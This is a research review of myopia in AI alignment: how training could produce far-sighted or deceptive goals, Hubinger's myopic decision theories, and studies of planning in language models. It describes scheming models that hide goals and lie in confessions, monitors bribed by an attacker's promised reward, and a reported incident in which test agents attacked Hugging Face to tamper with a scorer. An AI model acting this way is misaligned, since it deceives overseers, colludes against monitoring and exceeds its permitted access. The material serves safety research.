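Far-sighted systems can also lose reward by making mistakes. One might wrongly conclude that training has ended and act on its real goal too early. Or it might pass up a form of cheating that training happens to reward, to avoid attracting attention. Training can respond to this lost reward even though it never responds to the distant goal itself.

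Training can also correct far-sightedness when one episode affects another. For example, developers can train a model to confess, in a separately scored exchange, to having cheated on an earlier task. A model that optimises only the reward for the confession will tell the truth, but one that optimises reward across all episodes has an incentive to lie, because an honest answer may lead the developers to close the loophole. Training on confessions therefore penalises the second model for pursuing reward in later episodes.

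A sufficiently capable model can foresee that it will be penalised for acting on a beyond-episode goal, so it can confess, take the reward and keep the goal. Penalties might therefore change the goal, or they might teach the system not to act on it yet. Which happens first probably depends on how well the system understands its training when the penalties begin. Carlsmith describes a sequence in which the goal forms before that understanding. In his example, a model first comes to want coins over all time, when this makes no difference to its score. It later learns that it is in training, realises that surviving unmodified is the best way to get more coins, and begins to score well for that reason. From then on, the goal helps the model perform well, so gradient descent does little to change it.

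Several things might make a system more likely to form a goal that extends beyond the training episode. Carlsmith suspects that training on longer episodes gives a system more practice at thinking about distant consequences and a better understanding of them. He also has a "very hazy" intuition that a system trained to care about a month or a year is more likely to go on caring beyond that than one trained to care about five minutes. Much of the text that language models learn from refers to an AI by its model name, as if all its running copies were one individual. A model that understands "my reward" this way may care about every copy's reward, across many episodes, before reinforcement learning begins.

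Developers also act as an outer loop when they train several models, discard those that behave badly in evaluations, and deploy one that passes. A commenter under *Open Problems with Myopia* compares this to Krueger and colleagues' tests. Policy gradient training scores individual actions, so it should favour defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, but selection among whole policies could favour collusion.

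Redwood Research worries that such selection could replace visible misbehaviour with something harder to find. When an honest test exposes a point-seeker, the developers train again. Repeating this often enough may select for an influence-seeker, a system that aims to be the one the developers keep and will give up reward to achieve that. An influence-seeker need not have plans for the distant future, but its goals must extend beyond the episode in which the developers test it. Developers could limit this effect by taking care not to tune their training to the evaluations. But if training keeps producing misaligned models, they will keep finding misalignment, and competition may tempt them to stop looking for it.

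The same uncertainty allows for aims shorter than the episode. In language-model training that gives one reward at the end, every action gets credit for the same result. A system that chose each action for the whole episode's reward would therefore behave the same as one that chose each action only for the reward credited to it. Redwood Research suggests that MONA, which scores each step separately, would favour systems that pursue only the reward for each action. After training, developers could remove the approval term for deployed work and tell the system they had done so. Its actions would then all work towards the final result, and the system would be no less useful.

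Such a system might be safer because it could hardly seize control with a single action. But several actions together might still seize control, since whichever one gained control of the reward could secure reward for the others while giving up almost none of its own. Redwood Research doesn't expect real systems to have aims as tidy as any of these, and notes that MONA could instead produce a mixture of other drives.

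Mixed aims make even a weak interest in the future important. Suppose a system values an action at

*r* + ε*L*,

where *r* is its reward this episode, *L* is the action's contribution to some long-term goal, and ε is very small. In an honest test the difference in *r* is large, so the system behaves like a point-seeker. Where two actions earn the same reward, *L* decides between them, however small ε is. Redwood Research expects that a system like this could quietly undermine its developers when it saw little chance of being caught. It also suspects that long-term goals would tend to win if a deployed system reflected on its aims, because a goal of maximising present reward gives the system less reason to preserve that goal.

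### Rewards offered from outside the episode

*Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?*, a post from February 2026, asks whether later incentives can influence a point-seeker, which appears immune to them. The answer depends partly on what the system counts as reward for the current episode.

Suppose an AI that monitors other AIs earns 1 point for reporting an attack, and the attacking AI promises that, once it controls the company's computers, it will find the record of this episode and enter a score of 20. A monitor that counts only points received before the episode ends gains nothing from the promise. But another monitor might count any points credited to this episode, whenever they are entered. If it assigns probability *p* to the attacker winning and keeping its word, it values the promise at 20*p* and should let the attack through whenever *p* is above 1 in 20.

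Both monitors care only about reward for the current episode, and they earn the same points during training if nobody revises old scores. A short horizon must therefore limit when reward can arrive as well as which actions it covers. Capping the size of the reward would also help. If the monitor regards 1 point as the most an episode can be worth, the promise is worth only *p*.

Redwood Research discusses this possibility for monitors and doesn't know how seriously to take it. An AI that had taken over would need very few resources to reward a monitor, so the monitor might expect a reward without any explicit promise. The monitor might equally be too short-sighted to care. Redwood Research suggests that developers could avoid keeping records of what a monitor did, so that nobody could later train on that run. An AI in control might still find ways to reward the monitor that take more resources.

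For a distant offer to work, the system has to realise that an outsider might one day control its reward, infer what the outsider wants, and give some weight to a reward that arrives late. More capable systems will probably find the first two easier, and only the third depends on myopia.

A more speculative case, which Redwood Research takes from Carlsmith, involves no delay in reward. A myopic AI might believe that it is already in a simulation run by a future AI that has taken over. If it also believes the simulation rewards AIs for helping with a takeover, it can expect that reward within the current episode. Even a strict limit on when reward may arrive would not protect against this belief.

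### An interest in the scorer

Reward for the current task can also lead a system to act on the outside world without any distant offer. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) reports what two investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research learned about the agents' motives.

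The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked, and were less interested in stealing answers. Many agents had received tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the benchmark, and they were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. They mistakenly expected the scorer to check whether they had reached their answers by the intended method, but OpenAI had not included that check. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, says that the most common reason agents gave in their written reasoning for joining the attack was to learn how to trick or tamper with the scorer. Others hoped to find solutions to particular tasks or to obtain shared infrastructure and credentials.

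Although each agent was scored on a single run, the agents searched another company's systems for information about the scorer. An episodic objective removes the reward for effects that come after scoring, but a system can still look outside its test for ways to raise its score.

However, the agents' motives don't fit those of an agent that cares only about its own score. METR found that they were generally inclined to help their "peers", and that some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which such an agent would have no obvious reason to do. Some of these volunteers had little of their budget left, though, and so less to lose. METR's evidence comes from the agents' written reasoning, messages and actions. The investigators relied heavily on AI tools, which they call often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts, and they did not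 investigate how the behaviour arose in training. Their findings therefore can't show whether the agents had learned to want reward or a habit of beating scorers and helping other agents do the same.

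## Attempts to specify short-sighted reasoning

If reward doesn't determine a system's aims, developers could instead describe the reasoning they want and look for it inside the system. From 2019 to about 2022, Evan Hubinger, who posts on LessWrong as evhub, tried to describe myopic cognition precisely enough that developers could steer training towards it and check whether a trained model had it.

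### Properties that can be checked by looking

Hubinger was looking for the easiest property to train and verify that would make any well-performing model safe. In *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (2019), he distinguished behavioural properties from mechanistic ones. A behavioural property concerns what a model does on every possible input, so developers could confirm it only by trying every input. A mechanistic property concerns how the model works, so developers could in principle confirm it by inspecting the model. Only inspection could reliably expose the schemer among the merchant's three forecasters.

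Several readers doubted that myopia was the right property to look for. Alex Turner thought developers should instead check that a model penalises itself for becoming more able to achieve its objective. Abram Demski pointed out that a system with a one-second horizon would use up all the world's resources in the first half-second if that helped it in the second half.

Hubinger replied to Turner that in some training schemes myopia would make a model more useful. Suppose a model learns to predict the answers of a person who can consult the model. A far-sighted model might give her blank replies, because her later answers would be easier to predict if they didn't depend on its replies. A short-sighted model would make its best prediction of her current answer.

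### A button that costs the next agent ten points

In *Open Problems with Myopia*, Mark Xu and Hubinger examine what short-sighted reasoning would have to exclude. Their test case is a button that gives an agent 1 point in the current episode and takes away 10 in the next. They assume the agent wants reward and is time-limited myopic, meaning it counts only the current episode's points, so it should press the button every time. Refraining stands in for deceptive alignment because it trades reward now for reward later, so Xu and Hubinger want agents that reliably press.

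An agent that cares only about the present still has a stake in what its predecessor did, because it loses 10 points if its predecessor pressed the button. If agents in different episodes could negotiate, each might agree not to press the button, provided that the agent before it hadn't.

| What every agent does | From its own choice | From its predecessor's choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses | 1 | −10 | −9 |
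| Refrains | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The deal is worth 9 points to each agent within its own episode.

The agents can't negotiate, and the predecessor has already made its choice. But they know they run the same reasoning, so an agent can infer from its own decision whether its predecessor pressed. A superrational agent chooses as though choosing for everyone who reasons the same way, so here it refrains. (The post concludes that such agents might press, but its argument requires them to refrain.) Researchers use the term "acausal trade" for a deal between agents that cannot communicate or affect one another.

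A second version of the example needs no deal. Suppose pressing takes 10 points from every agent after the thousandth time step, and the agent doesn't know which step it is at. If it gives probability *p* to being one of the later agents, it expects pressing to bring

1 − 10*p*

points. At *p* = 5% that is half a point gained, and at 15% it is half a point lost. Once *p* passes 10%, the agent refrains for its own sake. A model that can't tell whether it is in training or already deployed might behave well for a similar reason. Xu and Hubinger call this anthropic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about which of several possible observers one is.

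A simpler case has two short-sighted players, Alice and Bob, in a prisoner's dilemma. Half the time, the game swaps their moves and scores Alice as if she had made the move Bob chose.

| Alice's expected points | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates, no swapping | 1 | −1 |
| She defects, no swapping | 2 | −1 |
| She cooperates, swapping possible | 1 | 0.5 |
| She defects, swapping possible | 0.5 | −1 |

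Without swapping, defecting never lowers Alice's score and sometimes raises it by a point. Swapping makes cooperating better for her whatever Bob does, because if she defected, half the time she would be defecting against herself.

The third problem comes from counterfactual mugging, a puzzle in which an agent pays because someone would have rewarded it, in other circumstances, for being the kind of agent that pays. Here the agent has two buttons. STOP ends the game and gives it 1 point. DEFERENCE takes 1 point from it and gives 10 to the previous episode's agent. An agent that already exists seems better off pressing STOP. But its predecessor could have pressed STOP too, and had reason to press DEFERENCE only if it expected its successor to do the same, which would leave the predecessor with 9 points. The current agent might be a simulation that its predecessor is running to predict whether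 its successor will defer. A deployed model that reasoned this way might defer to the values of its earlier versions.

Even a model that avoided all three problems could be myopic about the wrong thing. For any sequence of actions *a*₁*, *a*₂*, …, one can write down a goal for each step *t*,

*U*ₜ(*a*) = 1 if *a* = *a*ₜ*, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that maximises only the current step's *U*ₜ will carry out the whole sequence, even if that means behaving well for a thousand steps and then turning on its developers. So knowing that a model is myopic is never enough to guarantee safety. Xu and Hubinger doubt that this matters much in practice. The most worrying such goal, to do well at training itself, seems more complicated than ordinary training objectives, and they don't expect training to reach it through small steps that each improve performance.

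Myopia also does not prevent honest mistakes. An agent trying to imitate people might see someone buy paperclips, conclude that people acquire paperclips, and turn the universe into paperclips.

### Choosing a worse decision theory on purpose

Xu and Hubinger suggest that most of these failures occur because the agent is too clever, and that designers might deliberately give it what they call a dumb decision theory. The obvious starting point is causal decision theory (CDT), which compares actions only by what they cause. A CDT agent treats its predecessor's choice as settled, so pressing the button always gains it a point. The table compares CDT with their five requirements. The last column gives a later commenter's view of reward-seeking models, assuming developers train them in relevant environments.

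| The agent should always | Does CDT comply? | Would current training encourage it? |
|---|---|---|
| Defect against copies of itself | Yes | Yes |
| Try to cheat on acausal deals, and be unable to bind itself in advance | Yes | Yes, judging by a similar puzzle |
| Think it knows who it is | Perhaps | Only weakly, if at all |
| Refuse counterfactual muggings | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid turning into, or building, an agent of another kind | No | Hard to guarantee |

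CDT fails the last requirement because agents that keep deals often end up with more. A CDT agent can foresee this, so it has a reason to rewrite itself into an agent that keeps deals.

For the second requirement, *Open Problems with Myopia* points to Armstrong's work on making oracles reject deals. Several counterfactual oracles running at once could benefit from a bargain like the button agents'. An oracle whose answer people read gets no reward whatever it says, so it could use that answer to escape and then give top scores to oracles whose answers are still hidden. One of Armstrong's proposals for making oracles reject every such deal uses superrationality against itself. Even if these proposals worked perfectly, they wouldn't help with the second button example, where the agent refrains without making a deal with anyone.

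BoMAI might satisfy the third requirement because it plans with only its most probable world-model, and so ignores a small chance of being somewhere unexpected. One commenter objected that this doesn't help if the agent thinks it is probably in a simulation, and added that an agent can be certain both of who it is and that it is in a simulation. Designers would need it to believe something much more specific, roughly that humans built it and that no other intelligence arranged for those humans to exist. The commenter doubted that anyone can shape an AI's beliefs so precisely, and expected that making agents dumb in the required ways would be about as hard as aligning them.

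### Cutting the links to other agents

Later in 2021, Adam Shimi and Hubinger proposed a more exact rule in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*. They wanted a broader condition that would rule out deception without anyone having to define it. Time-limited myopia seemed unsuitable because nobody knows where to set the limit. If the limit is too short, the system is useless, and if it is too long, the system has time to deceive.

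LCDT stands for Lonely CDT. The agent decides as follows.

1. It starts with a causal model of its situation in which every decision by an agent carries a label.
2. It traces each path from its own decision to another agent's decision, or to one of its own later decisions, and cuts the last link in the path.
3. Where the other decision would have depended on its choice, it substitutes a fixed guess about what it will choose.
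4. It picks the action with the best effects in this altered model.

The agent still expects other agents to act, but treats their actions as something it can't change.

The following example simplifies one of Shimi and Hubinger's test problems to two rounds, with invented numbers. In each round, an agent and a person both choose between the same two actions, and the agent earns points if their choices match. A match is worth 1 point in the first round, when the agent knows what the person will choose, and 4 points in the second. If their choices differed in the first round, the person copies the agent's action in the second, so the agent earns 4 points. Otherwise she chooses at random, and the agent earns 2 points on average in the second round.

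An ordinary CDT agent misses deliberately, because missing earns 0 points now and 4 in the second round, while hitting earns 1 and then 2. The merchant's forecaster does the same thing when it gives a bad answer to get an easier question. An LCDT agent reasons as if its first move had no effect on her second. If its fixed guess is that it misses one time in ten, it expects the second round to be worth 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.2 points whatever it does now.

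| First move | Total under CDT | Total under LCDT |
|---|---|---|
| Match | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 2.2 = 3.2 |
| Miss | 0 + 4 = 4 | 0 + 2.2 = 2.2 |

The LCDT agent matches. A different guess would change both of its totals by the same amount, so it would match in any case.

In another test, the agent can't tell whether an overseer is watching. Defecting under supervision earns 1 point and ends the run, while defecting after deployment earns 4. An ordinary agent has some reason to cooperate now in the hope of reaching deployment. The LCDT agent doesn't believe it can affect the overseer, so the supervised case gives it no reason to prefer either action. The unsupervised case favours defecting, so the agent always defects. Shimi and Hubinger want this result because an agent that would defect after deployment also defects in training, where its developers can see it.

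In a comment, Koen Holtman, who wrote *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, compared LCDT to Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle. LCDT breaks the last link in any chain from the AI to a human decision, while the oracle breaks the first link.

### What a lonely agent can do

An LCDT agent has no reason to ask someone to open a door, because it doesn't believe that asking makes a difference. For the same reason, it wouldn't seek an overseer's approval if it modelled that approval as her decision. Shimi and Hubinger therefore suggest using it to simulate other systems. Their main example is HCH, Christiano's hypothetical setup in which a person answers a question with the help of copies of herself, who can consult further copies, and so on. HCH can't be run directly, but an LCDT agent would try to predict its answer and give the same one. LCDT wouldn't cut any links in this prediction,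 because HCH doesn't react to the agent.

Joe Collman, a commenter, argued that the altered model contradicts itself. Suppose an LCDT agent is considering burning a person's kite and had put the chance that it would do so at 10%. When it predicts the result of burning the kite, it is certain that the kite would be gone, but it also gives the person a 90% chance of still being able to steer it left or right, because it can't believe that its action changes the person's options. Hubinger accepted the contradiction but said that it arises only while the agent is choosing, and that the agent can keep learning from an accurate model the rest of the time.

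Collman also worried that such an agent would do any amount of harm to other agents for a tiny gain elsewhere. It might delete itself to free up disk space, since it assumes its future self will produce the same output regardless. Hubinger replied that LCDT is only meant to prevent deception, and that the agent would delete itself during training, when the developers would notice and correct it. He also thought the goal of imitating HCH would avoid most such harms, because HCH wouldn't delete the agent.

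But a sufficiently accurate simulation of people may contain parts that count as agents. An LCDT agent would then misjudge the effect of changing its simulation in any way that acts through those parts. Hubinger agreed this was a real concern. He hoped the agent could find a way to simulate HCH without agents, but conceded that doing so efficiently might be impossible.

The rule also depends on correctly labeling agents. If the model represents a person as many small mechanisms, none of them labeled as an agent, LCDT does not rule out deceiving that person. One commenter imagined an LCDT agent reasoning that it could never influence another agent, but that it had found some useful inputs to a "biological neural net".

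An LCDT agent can also be manipulated if it is unsure whether it is in a simulation. A hostile AI could run 1,000 simulated copies of the agent and reward them for taking an action the AI wants. If the original thinks it is equally likely to be any of the 1,001, it will conclude that it is probably simulated and may take that action. Cutting links to other agents doesn't prevent this, because the reward can come from a simple program, which isn't an agent.

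Another commenter objected that LCDT isn't really myopia, because an LCDT agent can still plan far ahead. It could start building a paperclip factory today if it expected its later self to finish the job and no other agent's decision lay between the first step and the paperclips. Shimi and Hubinger say this in their post too. In a reply, their side defended the rule as just myopic enough to prevent deception, and suggested "selective myopia" or "agent myopia" as a better name. The commenter thought these names were an improvement but still misleading. The objection to the word seems right, because LCDT limits whom an agent tries to influence, not how far ahead it plans. Evidence that a system is short-sighted in time therefore wouldn't show that it follows LCDT, or vice versa.

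### Can a short-sighted system make long-range plans?

In November 2021 Hubinger published *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*, partly in answer to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk. Hubinger's first step was to describe a simple, natural class of agents that could do everything people want from advanced AI but would never deceive them. His best guess for that class was myopic agents. Yudkowsky replied that describing such a class was the whole difficulty.

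Yudkowsky's example was an AI that designs a system of tiny machines to work in the physical world for hours or days. A successful design has to bring about particular distant effects, so whatever produces it has to be far-sighted in the relevant sense. He thought the short-sightedness of individual components mattered no more than a transistor's lack of a model of the future. Yudkowsky endorsed the commenter TekhneMakre's description of this as a kind of conservation law, under which a plan that brings about chosen distant consequences requires something to have reasoned about those consequences.

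Hubinger agreed, but said that by "myopic" he meant something about the agent's goal. An ordinary far-sighted agent chooses the action *a* that maximises

𝔼(*U*(the world after *a*)).

His agent chooses the action that minimises

*d*(*a*, *a*ᴴ),

the distance between its own action and the one HCH would take. It may have to think decades ahead to work out what HCH would do, much as a chess commentator can work out Black's plan without wanting Black to win. It has no use for any particular future itself, and so, on Hubinger's account, no reason to deceive anyone.

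Yudkowsky asked why such an agent wouldn't try to get more computing power to imitate better. Hubinger cited a proof by Turner that the general incentive to gain power disappears when a goal is defined over an agent's actions and observations instead of states of the world. He acknowledged remaining problems, including superrationality and the possibility that the agent would create other agents, but thought a suitable decision theory could deal with them.

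A commenter called dxu, arguing on Yudkowsky's behalf, posed a dilemma. If the model imitates a far-sighted process closely enough to be useful, it will also copy any deception in that process. If it doesn't, it will probably lose the planning ability that made the process worth copying. Hubinger's answer was to imitate a process that wouldn't deceive, such as HCH. Running HCH itself would take far too much computation, so developers need a model that predicts it.

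That raised the question of what myopia adds if HCH is already safe. Steven Byrnes, another researcher, offered his understanding of the plan. HCH is an idea, and developers have to run gradient descent to get a working model. A model that cared about its own future could deceive them about that training even while imitating a trustworthy process. Myopia is supposed to stop training from adding a danger that the process itself doesn't have.

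Edouard Harris restated the dispute in terms of Bob, a clever person everyone trusts. If people could copy Bob's brain into software and give him a million subjective years to think, he might solve the problem. Harris took Hubinger's proposal to be a substitute, a model trained on Bob's behaviour and run much faster. Yudkowsky answered that a copy faithful enough for this would come many years too late, and that imperfect Bobs would kill everyone if people scaled them up to do vast amounts of work. Hubinger accepted this objection to plain imitation, because a model trained on Bob's answers would probably acquire some other goal that happened to produce similar behaviour. He wanted a model whose actual goal was to imitate Bob, or an amplified version of him.

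Richard Ngo asked why training would give a model the goal of imitating HCH. A model that imitates HCH has to plan for the long term anyway, so adopting HCH's own goals seemed more natural to him. TekhneMakre similarly thought that a system able to reason about distant consequences was already close to one that pursues them, and that preventing the pursuit while keeping the reasoning was about half of the alignment problem.

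Hubinger's distinction is sound as a definition, since an agent can think about the future without having preferences about it. But his critics have the stronger argument about what training would produce. Hubinger himself told Ngo that training on imitation alone would most likely produce the wrong goal, and that this was why the plan had further steps. Those steps all depend on developers being able to tell what kind of model they have.

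### Checking before there is anything to hide

The next three steps of Hubinger's plan work like a proof by induction. First, developers find a way to check whether a model that isn't yet deceptive belongs to the myopic class. Second, they use this check early in training, before the model is capable of deception, to get a first model into the class. Third, they use a training procedure that keeps models in the class. If all three steps work, every later model is also myopic, and developers can correct its remaining faults by ordinary testing, because its good test results aren't deceptive. Hubinger expected finding the check to be the hardest step.

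He avoided looking for deception directly because a deceptive model would work against the inspectors. Penalising a model for signs of deception might only train it to hide them better. Finding no deception today also wouldn't show that the model will not become deceptive later. Myopia was meant to be a precursor that developers could check for earlier, while the model had nothing to hide.

By 2022 Hubinger had set out the conditions a property must meet to do this job. For myopia, they are roughly as follows.

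- No myopic model is deceptive.
- If a model isn't deceptive and the inspectors judge it myopic, they are right.
- One step of training can't turn a model that passes inspection into a deceptive one. In between there must be a buffer of models that fail inspection but don't yet deceive.
- Inside the buffer, training pushes the model back towards myopia.
- Requiring myopia doesn't cost much performance or make training much harder.

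The second condition sets no requirement for how the inspectors handle a deceptive model, because Hubinger assumed that such a model could fool them. Safety therefore depends on the third and fourth conditions, which keep training from ever reaching a deceptive model. A wide buffer makes this easier, but it also rules out more models that are harmless and useful. Hubinger noted that the buffer could be hard to guarantee if a small change in weights can cause a large change in how a model reasons.

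In 2021, Anthony DiGiovanni had raised a related doubt about Hubinger's suggestion that the current model could use the inspection tools while training its successor. The tools need to work only on models that aren't deceptive, and a more capable successor might already be deceptive. The buffer condition states what would have to be true for this not to happen, but it isn't evidence that real training satisfies it.

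Inspectors also need a specific property to check for. Shimi and Hubinger hoped that a stronger version of LCDT could provide one. Inspectors would check whether a model's decisions follow a rule of that kind and whether its picture of the world labels agents correctly. This test would wrongly reject models that are myopic in some other way. Shimi and Hubinger also suggested building LCDT on top of a learned model of the world, so developers would know the decision rule without having to discover it.

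### What became of the aim

Hubinger drafted the full agenda around 2020 but stopped working on it, and it later came out unfinished. In it he proposed scoring models on their internal reasoning as well as their behaviour, with "demonstrably myopic" as the leading candidate for what the overseer should look for. His interest in myopic systems continued in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, written with Jermyn and colleagues, which concentrates on one kind, the predictor.

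By the end of 2024, Hubinger was at Anthropic, working on model organisms of misalignment. AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024) describes this as creating models that are misaligned in various ways, then studying how the misalignment arises and whether developers can remove it. The earlier plan was to make sure that nobody ever had to deal with a deceptive model, whereas researchers using model organisms build misaligned models deliberately to test their methods on them.

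Recent attempts to detect short-sighted aims, such as Redwood Research's honest test and Højmark and colleagues' comparison of models with contrasting beliefs, mostly rely on behaviour. They can't confirm that a model is myopic in the sense Hubinger wanted in 2019, because a model that understands the test can choose how to respond to it.

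## How short-sighted language-model pretraining is

Developers already train one widely used kind of system on an objective that looks myopic. A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the first stage of its training, the model works through a huge amount of existing text. At each position it gives a probability to every token that could come next, and its loss is

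ℓₜ = −log *q*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁),

where *q* is the probability it gave to the token that did come next. A model that gave that token 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one that gave it 5% has a loss of 3.0. Training lowers the total over all positions. Since each loss concerns a single token, pretraining resembles the grain merchant's forecaster, which answers one question a day and collects its score that evening.

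### Three senses of the word

*How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a post from 2023, argues that pretraining is myopic in only one of three senses.

| Sense | What the model would be like | Does pretraining favour it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive myopia | It works out nothing about later text | No, because later text helps to predict the next token |
| Value myopia | It cares only about the accuracy of its next prediction | No, because errors at later positions also shape earlier computations |
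| Consequence-blindness | It ignores every effect of its own predictions | Yes, if the predictions can't influence the training text |

Cognitive myopia is much stricter than myopic cognition, which lets a system think about the future as long as it doesn't choose outputs for the sake of later steps.

A model predicting the next move in the record of a chess game does better if it works out how the opponent might reply. Choosing between "a" and "an" also takes some looking ahead, because the choice depends on the next word. In late 2022 a commenter on LessWrong gave GPT-3, an early large language model, a description of a fierce orange predator from India and stopped just before the article. GPT-3 gave "a" a higher probability than "an", which fits "a tiger". When the clues pointed to an orangutan, the split was about 55 to 45 between "a" and "an", perhaps because many people write "a orangutan".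 This was a rough test, because the two descriptions differed in several words.

The commenter took the result as evidence against myopia. Others disagreed, because guessing the animal helped GPT-3 predict the article, which was the next token. On their definition, a model stops being myopic only when it gives up accuracy on the next token to do better on later ones.

### Which errors train which part

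The case against value myopia rests on how language models are built. Nearly all of them are transformers, which run the same calculation at every position in a text. Through a mechanism called attention, the calculation at each position can use results from earlier positions. When a prediction late in the text is wrong, the gradient passes back through attention, so training also changes what the model computes at earlier positions.

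In a comment on the post, the researcher Caspar Oesterheld separated the pressures with a toy model. It learns from triplets (*x*, *z*₁, *z*₂), and has to predict *z*₁ from *x*, then *z*₂ from *x* and *z*₁. It has three parts:

*y* = *f*(*x*),  *ẑ*₁ = *g*₁(*y*),  *ẑ*₂ = *g*₂(*y*, *z*₁).

The part *f* processes *x* once, and both predictions use the result. The hats mark predictions, and *g*₂ receives the true *z*₁ from the training data, whatever *g*₁ predicted.

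| Part | Errors that change it | What training favours |
|---|---|---|
| *f* | Errors on *z*₁ and on *z*₂ | A compromise between the two predictions |
| *g*₁ | Errors on *z*₁ | The best prediction of *z*₁ |
| *g*₂ | Errors on *z*₂ | The best prediction of *z*₂ |

Suppose *x* is 10, *z*₁ is the tenth Fibonacci number, 55, and *z*₂ is the eleventh, 89. Suppose also that *g*₂ is too small to compute 89 by itself. *g*₁ could help by answering 55.0000000000034, which encodes the previous Fibonacci number in the decimals, so that *g*₂ would only have to add 55 and 34. Training doesn't encourage this, because the encoded number never reaches *g*₂ and, in any case, the update to *g*₁ ignores errors on *z*₂. If *g*₁ did start adding the decimals, training would remove them, because they make its answer slightly wrong.

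*g*₁ also doesn't learn to make the second question easier. If *z*₂ = 0 always follows *z*₁ = 0, while something complicated follows *z*₁ = 1, training still doesn't reward *g*₁ for predicting 0 too often.

If the shared part *f* is small, however, it can't do everything that would help both predictions, so it will sometimes produce a worse *z*₁ to get a better *z*₂. When *z*₁ is easy, most of *f*'s capacity should go to *z*₂. A model with enough capacity for both tasks wouldn't have to make this tradeoff. In a transformer, the internal results that later positions can read play the role of *f*.

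### Training with the path cut

Developers can test how much this matters by blocking the gradient at attention, so that later errors no longer change earlier computations. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* reports an informal test of this at Conjecture, an AI company, using four ordinary transformers and four blocked ones, with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters (weights). Blocking made the smallest model only slightly worse, but the effect grew with model size. The post gives no figures for these results and warns against treating them as strong evidence.

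Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, used measurements to separate two explanations for the information about later text found inside language models. In pre-caching, the model computes something at one position because a later position will need it. With breadcrumbs, the model computes whatever helps with the present token, and the results happen to be useful at later positions too. For example, there is evidence that a model retrieves facts about the Eiffel Tower as soon as the name appears. The 2023 post treats this as preparation for later words, since the next word is almost certainly "is". It could also be a breadcrumb if those facts help a little with predicting the next word.

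In a text of three tokens, the ordinary gradient has six parts. Three describe how the computation at each position affects its own loss. The others describe how position 1 affects the losses at positions 2 and 3, and how position 2 affects the loss at position 3. Wu and colleagues drop these other three and call the result myopic training. The myopia gap is the extra loss that results from training this way. The method resembles the stop-gradient in *Partial Agency*, but it blocks the training signal for earlier computations to help with later predictions. Ordinary pretraining already does not reward a model for influencing which text comes next.

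The first experiment uses a task that rewards preparation. The model receives a stream of random numbers and usually has to return the latest one. With probability *p*, it must instead return the sum of sin(10*x*) over the previous ten numbers. A small network can do this well if it computes and stores each sine when the number arrives, but it struggles to compute all ten at once.

| *p* | Loss, myopic training | Loss, ordinary training |
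|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 | 0.0074 |
| 0.3 | 1.03 | 0.0030 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.016 |
| 0.01 | 1.10 | 0.096 |

These losses are scaled by *p*, and a model that always answered zero would score 1.26. At *p* = 0.01, a stored sine has a roughly 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of never being useful, but the ordinary model still computed the sines.

The gap was much smaller for natural language. Wu and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter versions of GPT-2 on 4.6 million sequences of up to 64 tokens.

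| Version | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Predicts only the next token, using an ordinary model's stored results | 3.26 |
| Can't read earlier positions at all | 5.33 |

Removing the incentive to prepare raises the loss by 0.12, while removing access to earlier positions raises it by 2.05, so most of what later positions used seems to have been breadcrumbs. The third version measures how much next-token accuracy the ordinary model loses by preparing for later tokens. A second network that only has to predict the next token, with the preparation already done for it, lowers the loss by only 0.02.

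Wu and colleagues tested Pythia models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and the gap widened with size. They took these models after ordinary pretraining and trained them further on short sequences. Some of the larger models' loss may come from having to unlearn preparation they relied on, so this is weaker evidence than the GPT-2 comparison, though it agrees with the informal runs at Conjecture. Both sets of models are tiny by current standards, so the figure of 0.12 shouldn't be applied to current systems.

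### Choosing the rhyme first

Later studies looked for plans inside trained models. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found that internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model changed the middle of the line and ended it with "habit". In 25 other poems they injected an unrelated word as the plan, and the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because their tools missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

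These results came from one private model and a method that takes a lot of resources to repeat. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler method on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To make a model rhyme with "pain" instead of "sick", the researchers averaged its internal activity at the ends of lines with each rhyme and subtracted the "sick" average from the "pain" average. They then added 1.5 times the difference to the model's activity at the end of a line, and the model wrote the next line without further interference.

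The edit might have changed only the final word and left the rest of the line as it would have been. To check, the researchers deleted the first line and the last word, then had the model finish what remained. If the new ending still had the intended rhyme, the middle of the line must have been leading towards it. Lines written after the edit passed this test about as often as lines written without it.

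The same approach worked for questions. In all 23 models, pushing the model from the answer "eye" towards "heart" at the question mark also moved it from "an" to "a". This is far better evidence of planning than the GPT-3 test with the orangutan, because the question stays the same. Planning was stronger in larger models and in those further trained to follow instructions.

Researchers agree less about how far ahead models plan. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied Qwen-3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found internal features for a word such as "accountant" that caused the model to write "an". Planning improved with size, but even the large models seldom planned far ahead when writing couplets.

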